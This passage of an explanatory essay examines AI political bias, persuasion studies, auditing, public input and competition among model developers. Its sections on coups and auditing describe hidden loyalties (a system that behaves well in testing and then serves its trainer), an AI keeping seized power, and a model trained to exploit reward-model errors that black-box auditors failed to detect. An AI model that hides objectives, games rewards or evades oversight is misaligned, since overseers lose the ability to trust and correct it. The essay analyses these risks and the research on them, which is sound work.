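But Fisher and colleagues had given their models political instructions. To test whether a model's ordinary leaning has any effect, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, picked the models that had leaned furthest left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They had 1,523 Americans discuss a proposal on each subject, either with a model or without one. They told some models to argue their side and others only to stay on the subject and behave naturally.

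Participants ended on the model's side in 60% of conversations with the instructed models, against 50% with the others. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that the instruction added 10.6 percentage points. The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

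This is the best evidence against the fear that a leftward lean in today's models is changing their users' politics unnoticed. It is limited because each conversation lasted three minutes and most Americans already have a view on gun control. In another experiment, 1,912 people read accurate summaries of historical events from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. The GPT-4o summaries written without any instruction to persuade still left readers with more liberal opinions. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* attributes this to framing picked up in training. So a model's default leaning may matter most when people know little about a subject and aren't expecting an argument. In any case, a model's owner can make a harmless leaning persuasive by adding an instruction.

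### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), that someone could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. If AI systems surpassed the best human experts at planning, weapons development and cyberattacks, a leader could replace many of those people with machines. The researchers think heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies.

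"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make a coup easier. A workforce of AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader instead of to the law. A few people might have sole access to AI's most dangerous abilities. Or a system might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving whoever trained it.

Hidden loyalties are the closest match to what critics of the Singularity movement feared, because the system would serve its maker's purpose in every institution that used it. Ordinary testing might not reveal one, since the system could behave perfectly until it had a chance to act on that loyalty. A company that used the system to help train its successors might also pass the loyalty on, as Cloud and colleagues' teacher model passed on its preference for owls, though a plan to serve one person in secret is much more complicated than that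 preference.

The argument depends on systems more capable than today's, and on armed forces and ministries handing over work that people could otherwise refuse to do. That would take years and be hard to hide. Rival companies or states with similar systems could resist. Davidson and his colleagues could reply that they worry about sole access because it would remove that check, and that institutions often adopt new technology before they have worked out how to control it.

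A reader of *AI-enabled coups* raised a different problem on the discussion site LessWrong. Anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust the AI, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. The AI might keep the power for itself. That risk gives a would-be dictator a reason to hesitate, though an attempt would be just as dangerous for everyone else.

Training models to refuse to help with a coup is an obvious safeguard, but it lets the developer decide what counts as a coup and requires a government to trust that judgment. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early and much milder case of this problem. Davidson and his colleagues give reasons to take both sides' worries seriously.

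### Publishing the choices

The easiest remedy is to make developers publish their behaviour documents, system prompts, guidelines for raters and sources of training data. Outsiders could then compare what a company asked for with what its model does, which is how they learned so much about Grok. Publication works best against deliberate transfer, because somebody usually has to write the instruction down. It works less well against unintended transfer, which can happen through text with no political content, such as Liu and colleagues' mathematics exercises. It does little to reduce structural effects, such as a tax office's dependence on one company's model.

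Telling users about a slant has drawbacks too. The preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT tried to win them over while staying truthful. Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. The milder warning made ChatGPT 23% less persuasive, and the stronger one 28%.

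A warning about bias can protect people from a slanted model. But Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model, whose answers supported the consensus among economists. A warning seems to reduce trust whether or not the model is slanted, which gives political parties a motive to call every model biased.

Unless a law requires publication, the company also decides what to reveal, and it can leave out whatever embarrasses it.

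### Outside auditors

Auditors can check things that a company would not publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

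The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". It has four layers. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computers. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. But the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

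That is a little harsh, because most of these companies had not accepted an outside auditor before. But the accord covers dangerous abilities and systems that act without permission. Auditors do not have to look for political leanings or consider how many public services depend on one supplier. The accord could cover one structural danger, the hidden loyalty, if auditors checked for it as part of assessing a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals it should).

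How much an auditor finds depends on access. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. The experiment was small, with one hidden objective and four teams, but it suggests that an auditor without inside access could easily certify a model that has a hidden objective.

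If AI systems are audited, the auditor has some power over their design, and whoever appoints the auditor has more. An auditing firm that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, while one appointed by a government may look hardest for whatever that government dislikes. Assigning auditors at random from an approved list would weaken both incentives, but whoever approved the list would still have some influence.

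### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write a model's principles. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to propose 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers selected proposals with broad support in both of the opinion groups that emerged, and turned them into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

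Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, but the two scored similarly on a survey of political opinions. Public input therefore had little measurable effect on the model's politics, possibly because principles are only one influence among many, or because both models learned from the same text.

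Selecting for agreement has a political effect because it leaves the company to decide questions on which people disagree. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a model should put the common good or individual liberty first. Yudkowsky's plan to act only where people's wishes cohered had the same difficulty.

OpenAI's later exercise left the company with even more discretion. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. They mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages but declined to let its models write political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of large-scale persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest this was sensible. The refusal also shows that the public had only an advisory role.

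Neither company asked the public about structural questions, such as who should own it, which armies it should supply or whether it should build a more capable model. A citizens' assembly could discuss them, but its decisions would be binding only if a law made them so.

### Competing models and public ones

If several developers offer good models, a customer who dislikes one can leave. Competition is the most direct remedy for dependence, because a supplier that expects to lose its customers can't dictate terms. It would also make a coup harder, since no small group would have sole access to the best systems. The effect of competition depends on how easily customers can switch. Also, if ten developers rent computers from the same three cloud companies, those companies have a good deal of power over all ten.

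Competition does less to vary the opinions that models state, since rival companies' models gave Barmettler much the same answers on Swiss policy. Where models differ, users may choose badly. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer several perspectives, cites a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than human judges do, and that people trust and prefer them. A market could therefore produce different chatbots to confirm different users' prejudices. Competition may also lead developers to spend less time on testing.

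Local models can help people whose language or politics the large companies neglect, but their developers may have to satisfy a local government, as with TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda. When anyone can download and alter a model, no company controls how it is used, which limits the company's power but also removes its safeguards.

Public ownership or funding changes who holds power more than the other options do, since it can take design decisions away from private shareholders altogether. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on a publicly owned supercomputer, and published its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. Public offices can run it themselves, so no supplier can cut them off or read their questions. Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, and matching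 them would cost far more than most governments have been willing to spend.

A public model's stated opinions wouldn't automatically be more balanced. It would still learn from much the same text, and a minister who appoints its managers could demand changes to its guidelines as easily as Musk can demand changes to Grok. Separating funding from editorial decisions, as some countries do for public broadcasters, would help. No large company has an obvious reason to run the experiment with oppositely slanted base models, but a public developer could run it and publish the results.
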